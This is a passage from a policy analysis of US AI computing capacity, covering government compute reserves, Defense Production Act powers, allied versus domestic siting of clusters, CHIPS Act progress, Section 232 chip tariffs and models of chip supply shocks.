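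The rules for calling on the reserve would cause most of the disagreements. A missile strike is easy to recognise as grounds for a claim, but a developer might also claim chips after a dispute with its landlord. Officials would also have to choose between developers if several lost capacity and the reserve could not supply them all.

**Government-owned clusters** would avoid some of these disputes, because no private customer would have to give up computing time. The government could build them on its own land and apply stricter security. In normal times, scientists and the armed forces could use them, as long as their work could stop at short notice.

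They would be much more expensive as a pure reserve. A cluster big enough for one training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 133 MW of IT power. It would cost around $5.9 billion to build and equip, and $1.2 billion a year over its life, almost four times the price of the private clause. It would also soon be too small if training runs keep growing at their past rate. A contract for a share of private capacity could grow with the industry, since companies replace their chips for commercial reasons.

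Software compatibility is another reason to prefer private clusters. A developer whose code runs on Google's chips could not easily move to a government machine built with Nvidia's, whereas a private reserve could include several types of chip. A public cluster makes most sense if agencies would use it fully for secret work or research, with its role as a reserve a secondary benefit.

### Emergency powers over private machines

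Without a reserve contract, the government might try to order private companies to make room for training. The law most likely to allow this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president two relevant powers:

- With a priority order, the president can make a company fill a contract needed for national defence before its other contracts.
- With an allocation order, the president can direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities for the same purpose.

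The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. It also protects companies from claims by customers whose orders they delay to fill the government's. Agencies routinely place priority orders for military equipment, and the government used the Act for medical supplies during the 2020 pandemic.

As far as the public record shows, no president has used the Act to take AI chips away from customers so that another company could train a model. Computing time looks like a service and a cluster looks like a facility, but no court has decided whether the Act covers them as such. Training a commercial model might not count as national defence unless the armed forces or another agency needed the model. Priority orders normally start with a government contract, so a private developer would probably need an agency to sponsor its training run. Customers who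 lost access to chips could demand compensation from the government, even if they could not sue the cloud company.

A court case lasting several weeks would remove much of the order's benefit, because a developer can make up a small loss of capacity through ordinary growth in about the same time. The order would also have to name suitable chips in large, well-connected clusters, and officials could not identify those chips quickly without an inventory.

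The Act has a less coercive provision that may be more useful. It lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. Developers could use such an agreement to settle in advance whose experiments would stop and what rent they would pay each other. This provision is also untried for AI training.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that putting some customers ahead of others "risks misfiring" in an industry that changes so quickly. Their warning is about scarce parts, but it applies at least as strongly to computing time. If investors thought the federal government might reassign their chips, some would build their next cluster abroad.

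### At home, with allies, or everywhere

The choice among these policy tools depends partly on where the United States wants the rest of the world's AI capacity to be. There are three competing positions on this in Washington, and the Trump administration has supported parts of each.

Supporters of keeping frontier training at home want the most valuable models under American law and protection. CSIS quotes a February 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance promised that "the most powerful AI systems are built in the U.S." Domestic sites are out of reach of Iranian drones and foreign governments, and the country keeps the jobs and tax revenue. But this position depends on American sites getting enough power and public consent, both of which became harder to get in 2026.

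Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition of democracies because they doubt the United States can build enough alone. AI data centres worldwide will probably use more than 100 GW by 2030. They cite an estimate that the American grid added only about 50 GW of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023, although growth has since accelerated. Canada has hydroelectric power, Northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Spreading construction among these countries would also ease political backlash in each.

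They consider the Gulf too small and too dangerous to replace these allies. Running 100 GW of data centres all year takes about 876 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than all the Gulf countries together generated in 2023. Allies also control parts of the supply chain that the United States cannot quickly replace, including chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea and chipmaking machines from Japan and the Netherlands. Hosting data centres would give these allies a stake in the success of American technology.

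To bring this about, they propose faster approval of investments between members and export rules that favour members. Their plan is similar in structure to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but they would negotiate the terms with allies instead of imposing them. They also argue that a clear lead for democracies would leave more room for caution about the safety of powerful AI.

Their own evidence also shows that the allies are far behind the United States. All of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing capacity than New Carlisle. Getting power takes much longer in the United Kingdom and Germany than in the United States, though Canada and Finland are better prospects.

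Allies would also gain some power over the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI infrastructure with OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and argue that withdrawing even a single-digit percentage of world supply could do real harm. For training, the harm would be modest at present growth rates, since losing 5% of capacity would amount to a delay of about three weeks. It would be greater if growth slowed or if the 5% belonged mainly to one developer.

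Supporters of widespread exports of American infrastructure give more weight to markets and influence. Countries that build on American chips and cloud services keep relying on American suppliers for updates and replacements, and their payments help fund the next generation of that technology. This reasoning motivated the Gulf agreements of 2025 and Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure the AI supply chain. The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, so members need not be democracies.

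The risk that China will supply any country the United States refuses, a common argument for wide exports, is limited for now because Huawei's output is so small compared with Nvidia's. The commercial argument is stronger, since many foreign customers need local data centres and will buy them from someone. But wide exports leave American developers exposed to events like the March attacks unless they keep their critical work elsewhere.

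### Deciding by workload

The three positions conflict less if the government bases its decisions on the work each cluster does, as Brookings recommends. Serving customers abroad requires foreign sites, but pre-training does not. The table applies this idea using the security and communication needs of each kind of work.

| Work | Sensible location | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | United States | An interruption is expensive, and the weights are valuable |
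| Experiments and reinforcement learning on unreleased models | United States, or secure sites in close allies | The work is easy to move, but the weights are still secret |
| Running a developer's best released models | Allies, and other countries with strict security | Customers need it nearby, but thieves could copy the weights |
| Running models with public weights | Any country that export rules allow | There are no secret weights to steal |

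Ease of moving cannot be the only test, as reinforcement learning shows. Losing one site does little harm, but every group of chips that generates attempts holds a copy of the unreleased model, which adds to the risk of theft.

Moving training and research home also reduces the domestic capacity that developers would need if they lost their foreign chips. By the earlier estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025, using foreign chips only for inference, instead of only for training and research, would have reduced that need by about 300,000 H100-equivalents without any new construction.

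Enforcement is difficult because the same chips can switch between serving customers and training a model within a day. Outsiders can see a building's size and estimate its power use, but they cannot see what program it is running. The government would therefore have to rely on company reports, inspections and penalties for false statements. It could also limit the size of clusters in riskier countries, and satellite images can help check compliance. However, a limit low enough to prevent a training run would also restrict how many customers the site could serve.

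## How a compute target compares with the goals of chip manufacturing policy

American developers can choose where to put a cluster, but they have much less choice about where its chips come from. Most come from Taiwan, and owners replace them every few years. Since 2022, the United States has had a policy to increase domestic production of advanced chips. That policy's goals are for factory output, while a target for domestic training capacity is for machines already running, so a country can meet one without meeting the other.

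### What the CHIPS Act set out to do

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in July 2022, and President Biden signed it in August. It provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for building and modernising plants and $11 billion for research. Companies apply to the Commerce Department for grants and loans, and the department pays as they reach agreed milestones, such as starting production.

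The Act has no production target. The Commerce Department set goals for 2030 in *Vision for Success*, a document of February 2023:

- at least two new plant clusters for leading-edge logic chips, which do calculations
- several large plants for advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory chips into one component
- large-scale production of leading-edge memory chips at a competitive cost
- more production of older kinds of chip, for products such as cars and weapons

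A plant cluster is a group of chip factories close enough to share suppliers, workers and utilities, not a cluster of AI chips.

Two plant clusters could produce many chips or few. In February 2024, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, quantified the ambition by saying the United States was on track to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030. In 2022, the United States had 0% of the world's capacity to make the most complex logic chips and Taiwan had 92%, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington.

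The Act also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company invests in a chip plant or a factory for chipmaking equipment, but not in an AI data centre. In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% for plants that enter service from 2026 onwards, but kept the condition that construction must begin by the end of 2026. The credit has no overall limit, so it can cost taxpayers more than the grants do.

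### Shares, tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

The Trump administration kept the Act's funding in place but wanted more in return. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, so Intel gained little beyond what it had already been promised.

In January 2026, Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*). Five months earlier, Trump had threatened a 100% tariff.

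The tariff applies only to chips whose speed and memory bandwidth both fall within one of two narrow bands, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. The higher band stops at a "total processing performance" of 21,100. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A GB200 chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 40,000, so the chips in the newest American clusters are too fast for the tariff to cover. Trump had earlier agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China if the US government took 25% of the proceeds, so the tariff may be partly a way to collect that money on chips that pass through the United States.

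Chips inside the bands are also exempt from the tariff for several uses, including research, repairs and American data centres that add more than 100 MW of load for AI. A second phase could bring "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. In September, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay tariffs and that others should expect to. The administration had still not announced the rate for the wider tariffs by late November, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

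Taiwan negotiated its tariff terms in advance, in a January 2026 agreement. Its companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) calls the exchange "tariffs-for-investment", because the tariff relief depends on how much capacity the companies plan and complete in the United States.

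According to the Commerce Department's summary of the agreement, a Taiwanese company building an American plant can import 2.5 times the plant's planned output free of the Section 232 tariff. Once the plant is finished, the company can import 1.5 times its output duty-free. The plant's own production makes up the difference, so the company can still supply American customers with 2.5 times the plant's output without paying the tariff. The tariff on imports above the quota would be at most 15%.

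### Results up to late 2026

An AI chip needs more than a logic plant. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs to the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

- logic wafers, which TSMC makes with processes that the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometres
- a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS, also from TSMC
- high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic chip and feed it data

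The scarcest of the three sets the limit. If L, P and M are the numbers of finished chips that the country's logic, packaging and memory plants could each support, then:

domestic output of finished AI chips = smallest of (L, P, M)

A country that made a fifth of the world's leading-edge logic chips but had no advanced packaging could not finish a modern AI chip without foreign help. Measuring progress by the logic goal alone therefore overstates how close the United States is to making AI chips on its own.

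The table lists the main projects with CHIPS Act grants. The amounts come from the Commerce Department's final awards of 2024, and the planned dates from company announcements in 2025.

| Product | Company and location | Grant | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, Arizona | $6.6 billion | One of six planned plants running in early 2026 |
| Leading-edge logic | Intel, Arizona and three other states | $7.9 billion, later part of the share deal | Newest Arizona plant began production in late 2025 |
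| Leading-edge logic | Samsung, Texas | $4.7 billion | Start planned for 2026 |
| Memory | Micron, Idaho and New York | $6.2 billion | First Idaho output planned for 2027 |
| Packaging of high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Indiana | $0.5 billion | Planned for 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | Amkor, Arizona | $0.4 billion | Planned for 2028 |

Logic chip production is furthest ahead. A large share of the chips made at TSMC's operating plant reportedly work, but according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the Arizona site will need time before it can meet a substantial part of demand. The grant would cover only 4% of TSMC's planned investment there, which had reached $165 billion. Arizona, where Intel also makes leading-edge chips, comes closest to being one of the two plant clusters. Samsung's site in Texas is the main candidate for the other.

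What counts as "leading-edge" also changes as chipmaking advances. TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, but the company began producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025. The United States has to keep adding newer processes as well as more plants to hold a fifth of leading-edge output.

Memory and packaging are further behind. On the companies' timetables, AI chips made in Arizona would still have needed packaging in Asia at the end of 2026. But suppliers have started to follow the plants to the United States. 聯合新聞網 reports that GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company with a new Texas factory that makes the silicon discs used for chips, has signed its largest contract ever, a ten-year agreement with Micron.

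### How much AI hardware the country imports

The Commerce Department investigation behind the tariffs found that the United States "fully manufactures only approximately 10 percent of the chips it requires". Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) quotes the finding and notes that the department had not published its report. The 10% figure covers all chips, including those in cars and phones, so it is weak evidence about AI hardware on its own.

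Trade records are more relevant. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up three customs categories that include servers, graphics processors and their parts. American imports in these categories rose from about $5.8 billion in January 2022 to $24.3 billion in July 2025, almost half the world's total that month. Taiwan supplied $12.9 billion of the July 2025 imports, or 53%, up from 27% in January 2023. Taiwan recorded $13.3 billion of exports to the United States that month, which is close to the American figure even though the two countries classify the goods differently.

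These categories include ordinary computers and miss some AI products. They also understate dependence on Taiwan, because a server assembled in Mexico counts as Mexican even if TSMC made its processors.

Dependence has probably grown since. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). That is nearly $24 billion a month, about as much as all three of the Federal Reserve's categories combined a year earlier.

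### The two goals side by side

| | Domestic AI clusters | Domestic leading-edge chip plants |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share at home | About 72% of capacity added worldwide since 2022 | 0% of capacity for the most complex logic chips in 2022 |
| Possible suppliers | Five hyperscalers and many smaller cloud companies | TSMC, Samsung and Intel for logic; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory |
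| Building time | Typically 18–30 months to the first running chips | About three and a half years for TSMC's first Arizona plant |
| Asset life | Three to six years for chips, decades for buildings | Often ten years or more for machines, though their products soon stop being leading-edge |
| Who pays | Mostly companies and their lenders, with some tax breaks | Companies, with federal grants and a 35% tax credit |
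| Private reason to build at home | Strong where power is available quickly | Weak without subsidies or tariffs |
| Sudden loss of everything abroad | A delay of about 2.6 months at present growth | Almost no new AI chips, possibly for years |

Private incentives explain why chip manufacturing has a large public programme and the compute target has none. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that building a chip plant in the United States and running it for ten years cost about 30% more than in Taiwan or South Korea, largely because of foreign subsidies. A company that ignored national security would therefore build in Asia. The trade group was lobbying for American subsidies at the time, but the location of the world's plants supports its claim that Asia is cheaper.

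Building a data centre in the United States carries no comparable cost penalty, because the most expensive part, the computing equipment, costs about the same everywhere. Companies have built most of their clusters there without a programme like the CHIPS Act.

The few companies able to build AI chip plants have more bargaining power with a government than any data centre developer has, because they are harder to replace. If Oracle drops a project in Texas, Microsoft or a smaller cloud company can take over the site. If TSMC stopped expanding in Arizona, only Samsung and Intel could try to replace it, and neither makes a comparable share of the world's AI chips.

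Economists at the US International Trade Commission estimate that a major disruption of chip trade with Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59%, according to ITIF. This figure is an average over many kinds of logic chip, including some that other countries also make, and buyers might not be able to get the newest AI chips at any price.

Bloomberg Economics gives a much larger figure, estimating that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, in its first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). That total includes far more than chips, so it cannot be used as the value of a chip plant in Arizona. But it does show that such a war, the event most likely to cut off AI chips, would also do enormous damage elsewhere and leave the government with many other emergencies.

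RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* finds that without earlier investment in alternative plants, there are "generally no good options" if China gains control of Taiwan, whether peacefully or by force. A developer that loses a foreign cluster can recover through normal growth, but that growth depends on a supply of new chips, so a country has to build alternative plants before it loses that supply.

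### A stock and a flow

Installed clusters are a stock, an amount that exists at one moment. Chip plants produce a flow, an amount per year. With K for the chips installed at the start of a year, the two are related as follows:

chips installed a year later = K × (1 − f − r) + A

Here f is the share of chips that break down for good each year, r is the share that owners retire because newer ones are better, and A is the number of new chips that arrive.

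Suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity, all at home, and imports every chip. Its capacity normally doubles every nine months. Then all chip imports stop for two years. The table uses an illustrative failure rate of 5% of chips per year. At 10%, the second row would end with 81 units instead of 90.

| Case | After one year | After two years | How far behind when imports resume |
|---|---|---|---|
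| Imports continue | 252 | 635 | Not behind |
| Imports stop, and owners keep every working chip | 95 | 90 | 25 months |
| Imports stop, and owners retire another 20% a year | 75 | 56 | 31 months |
| Imports stop, but domestic plants supply a fifth of normal purchases | 126 | 199 | 15 months |

The last column gives the equivalent delay, which is the time normal growth would need to close the gap. In the second row, two years without growth account for 24 of the 25 months, and broken chips add only a little over one month. The third row shows why owners should not retire old chips on schedule, though they would have no reason to do so while they could not buy new ones.

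Without new chips, developers could keep training on existing clusters for a while. The United States is on course to have about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If 5% failed each year, 34 million would remain after two years, enough for 20 simultaneous runs ten times the size of Grok 4's if the chips did nothing else. But the largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. If a run ten times the size of Grok 4's is typical of late 2026, a single run two years later would require between 26 and 41 million H100-equivalents on the same trend. Long before that, developers would have to stop making their runs larger and rely on better methods.

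In the reverse case, a country makes all its own chips but keeps 80 of its 100 units abroad, and loses those 80 overnight. Its factories still work. If it has the buildings and power to install every new chip at home, including those meant for foreign sites, it returns to 100 units in about eight months. If it doesn't, and the remaining 20 units grow at the usual rate, recovery takes 21 months.

The second country is hurt far more at first, because it can do only a fifth of its work. The first country is almost unaffected initially, but its position worsens every month until imports resume. The United States is much more like the first country, because most of its clusters are at home and most of its chip supply is abroad.

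It could meet the capacity condition on the day that imports stopped and still fail it later, as chips broke down or training needs grew. A second condition covers this:

yearly domestic output of AI chips ≥ (f + r) × D

D is still the domestic capacity, and output must be measured in the same units. In the example, replacing only the chips that fail takes 5 units in the first year, about 3% of normal purchases. Replacing another 20% for age takes 25 units, about 14% of what the country would normally buy if it retired chips on that schedule.

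The CHIPS Act's aim of making a fifth of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States could be enough to keep the fleet of AI chips at its present size and fairly modern. Maintaining a fleet takes far fewer chips than doubling it every nine months. The comparison is loose because phones and laptops also use leading-edge logic, and AI chips would need domestic packaging and memory too.

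Stockpiling chips is a poor alternative. At the import rates of early 2026, a six-month reserve would cost roughly $143 billion. Unlike an oil reserve, it would lose much of its value within a few years because newer chips would do more work for the same power.

### Who is more exposed to a chip shock

China would suffer as well. In October 2026, Daniel Carey estimated for Epoch AI that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. He traced chips through the two economies with input-output tables and modelled two kinds of shock, the loss of supply from Taiwan and a wider separation of the two countries' trade.

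An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. It can reveal dependence that direct purchases hide. Suppose a carmaker spends $2 on chips for every $100 of cars, and another $10 on electronic parts whose makers spend 15% of their revenue on chips. The cars then depend on $3.50 of chips, not $2. Economists extend this through every layer of suppliers at once with a matrix:

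x = (I − A)⁻¹ × y

In this formula, y lists what final customers buy from each industry, and x lists the total each industry must produce to supply them. A lists each industry's purchases per dollar of its output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. Researchers can reduce the supply of chips in such a model and trace the effect on products that contain chips.

The method has well-known limits. A standard table assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, but a firm short of chips may redesign its product or save the chips for its most profitable products. The table also measures inputs by their price, so a one-dollar chip looks unimportant even if a $40,000 car can't leave the factory without it, unless the model treats the chip as essential. Statistical agencies also publish the tables years late and in broad categories, a serious weakness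 for studying an industry that has grown as fast as AI.

The ratio of 2.7 also compares whole economies and depends on everything each country makes with chips, so it does not mean that Chinese AI training would fall 2.7 times as far as American training. The American loss could still be large. If a shock cut China's output by 8%, the same ratio would imply a loss of about 3% for the United States, which would be a severe recession.

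The estimate is more useful for judging who would want such a shock. A Chinese government that expected to suffer more than its rival would have an economic reason not to cause one. But an earthquake in Taiwan could still cause one, and governments have started wars at great cost to their own economies.

### Whether clusters abroad repeat the history of chips

Trump and Brookings both compare overseas data centres with overseas chipmaking. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, reports that when Trump threatened his tax in November, he said that letting chipmaking move abroad "was very destructive to our country". On this view, the United States is about to repeat the mistake with data centres and should stop it early.

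Brookings calls the comparison between AI infrastructure and chipmaking "useful, if imperfect". It does not expect AI infrastructure to become as concentrated as chipmaking is in Taiwan. But if training clusters did become concentrated in a few places abroad, the United States might have to promise to defend those places, as it faces pressure to do for Taiwan.

The comparison with chip manufacturing holds best for how fast capacity declines and how hard the decline is to reverse. The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to about 12% in 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. No single plant opening in Asia looked like a crisis. Trying to reverse the decline has taken tens of billions of dollars, and the results are still partial after four years. If the government waited to act until most computing clusters were abroad, rebuilding capacity at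 home could cost a similar amount.

Chipmaking moved abroad for reasons that mostly do not apply to data centres. A chip plant improves with practice, as engineers learn over years which of hundreds of steps ruin a wafer. The company with the most customers gets the most practice, which brings it more customers. This helped TSMC get and stay ahead of its rivals. A data centre in Abu Dhabi gains no such lead over one in Ohio, because the two do the same work if they have the same chips, network and software. A developer can also copy a finished model from one to the other in hours.

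Chip manufacturing and computing capacity also differ in who owns the facilities and where the experts live. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, and most of its experienced engineers live in Taiwan. American companies own or rent many of the foreign clusters they use, and the people who design the models mostly work in the United States. If a site in Finland closed, Google would lose machines but still know how to build and run other sites.

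The United States also still has most of the clusters. Even at its full 5 GW, the UAE campus would be smaller than the five largest American sites combined, which should have about 9.1 GW of IT power by 2028.

The analogy therefore supports monitoring how concentrated foreign clusters become, especially in one country or with one developer. It gives little support to taxing every data centre abroad. It applies most directly to the chips themselves, because the United States would still depend on Taiwan if it filled a data centre in Ohio with Taiwanese processors.

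### Where the two goals conflict

The first conflict is over price, because a tariff encourages companies to make chips in the United States by making imports more expensive, and the largest buyers of advanced imports are the companies building American clusters. A gigawatt of IT power needs about $30 billion of computing equipment. If a 25% tariff applied to all of it and sellers passed on the full amount, the total cost of the gigawatt would rise from $44 billion to $51.5 billion, and the same budget would buy 15% less capacity. If that happened across the country for a year, the United States would end the year with about 9% less capacity than planned, a delay of around five weeks.

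Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a lower cost using more cautious assumptions. They model a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it, and find a loss of $172 million for a 100 MW site. The loss from a 5% tariff is exactly a quarter as large, so losses appear to rise in proportion to the tariff. On that basis, a 25% tariff that buyers paid in full would cost about $358 million, roughly two-thirds of the cost of opening a year late. Their estimate differs from the simpler calculation partly because their tariff applies only to servers from Taiwan.

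A server tariff would also encourage companies to build clusters abroad, because they owe no American duty on chips shipped straight from Taiwan to Finland. Trump's threatened tax would have the opposite effect. If the government adopted both, companies would pay more wherever they built, and the effect on location would depend on which charge was higher.

So far the exemptions have prevented most of this damage. Hsiao notes that companies paid almost no tariff on the $143.2 billion of imports in the first half of 2026. A 25% tariff could have cost them $36 billion, nearly as much as the CHIPS Act's total funding for manufacturing.

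Data centres cannot count on keeping the exemption. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review by 1 July, and *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan 2026) found that it was still unpublished in late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimates that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also expects that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that is about 10 GW. The association represents the companies that would pay, so its figures are probably near the high end, but ending the exemption would clearly hurt the economy and reduce domestic capacity.

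The 100 MW threshold creates a smaller problem, because the 20 to 30 MW sites that some developers now want would not qualify for the tariff exemption by themselves. This has little effect while the newest chips fall outside the tariff's bands, but it would matter much more if the second phase covered all AI chips and kept the same threshold.

Other tariffs can raise costs even when chips are exempt. In late November the administration proposed new duties on 14 economies, including Taiwan, China and the European Union. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that servers, chips and most chipmaking machines are exempt, apart from an extra duty of up to 10% on technology from China. The exempt list does not include some parts for chip-testing machines or lithium-ion batteries, which data centres need for backup power and on-site solar plants. The proposal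 could therefore raise costs for both clusters and chip plants. The administration has until 11 March 2027 to announce its final decision.

Exempting data centres from a chip tariff weakens its support for domestic manufacturing. Operators of AI clusters are among the largest buyers of leading-edge chips, and a tariff that spares them gives them little reason to choose American-made ones. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. Someone has to pay that difference if production in Arizona is to keep growing.

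Taxpayers pay for grants and tax credits, so these policies conflict less with building clusters than tariffs do. A price premium paid by chip designers would also be easier to bear than a tariff on finished servers, because making the chip is only part of a server's price. A 20% increase in the cost of making chips raises the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity by much less than a 25% tariff on whole servers.

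Chip plants and AI clusters also compete for large amounts of steady electricity, high-voltage transformers and skilled electricians, and both industries are expanding in Arizona and Texas. A training cluster can pause for a few hours, but an interruption at a chip plant can ruin the wafers being processed. Where power is short, giving the plant an uninterrupted connection and the training cluster a flexible one would serve both goals.

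The conflict over tariffs is worse because a tariff raises the cost of clusters from the day it takes effect, while a new chip plant takes more than three years to produce anything. The agreement with Taiwan partly addresses this by letting companies import duty-free up to a quota while they build, but the quota depends on each company's own American plants. A chipmaker with no American plant would have no quota, and its customers could pay the higher price for years before a domestic supplier was ready.
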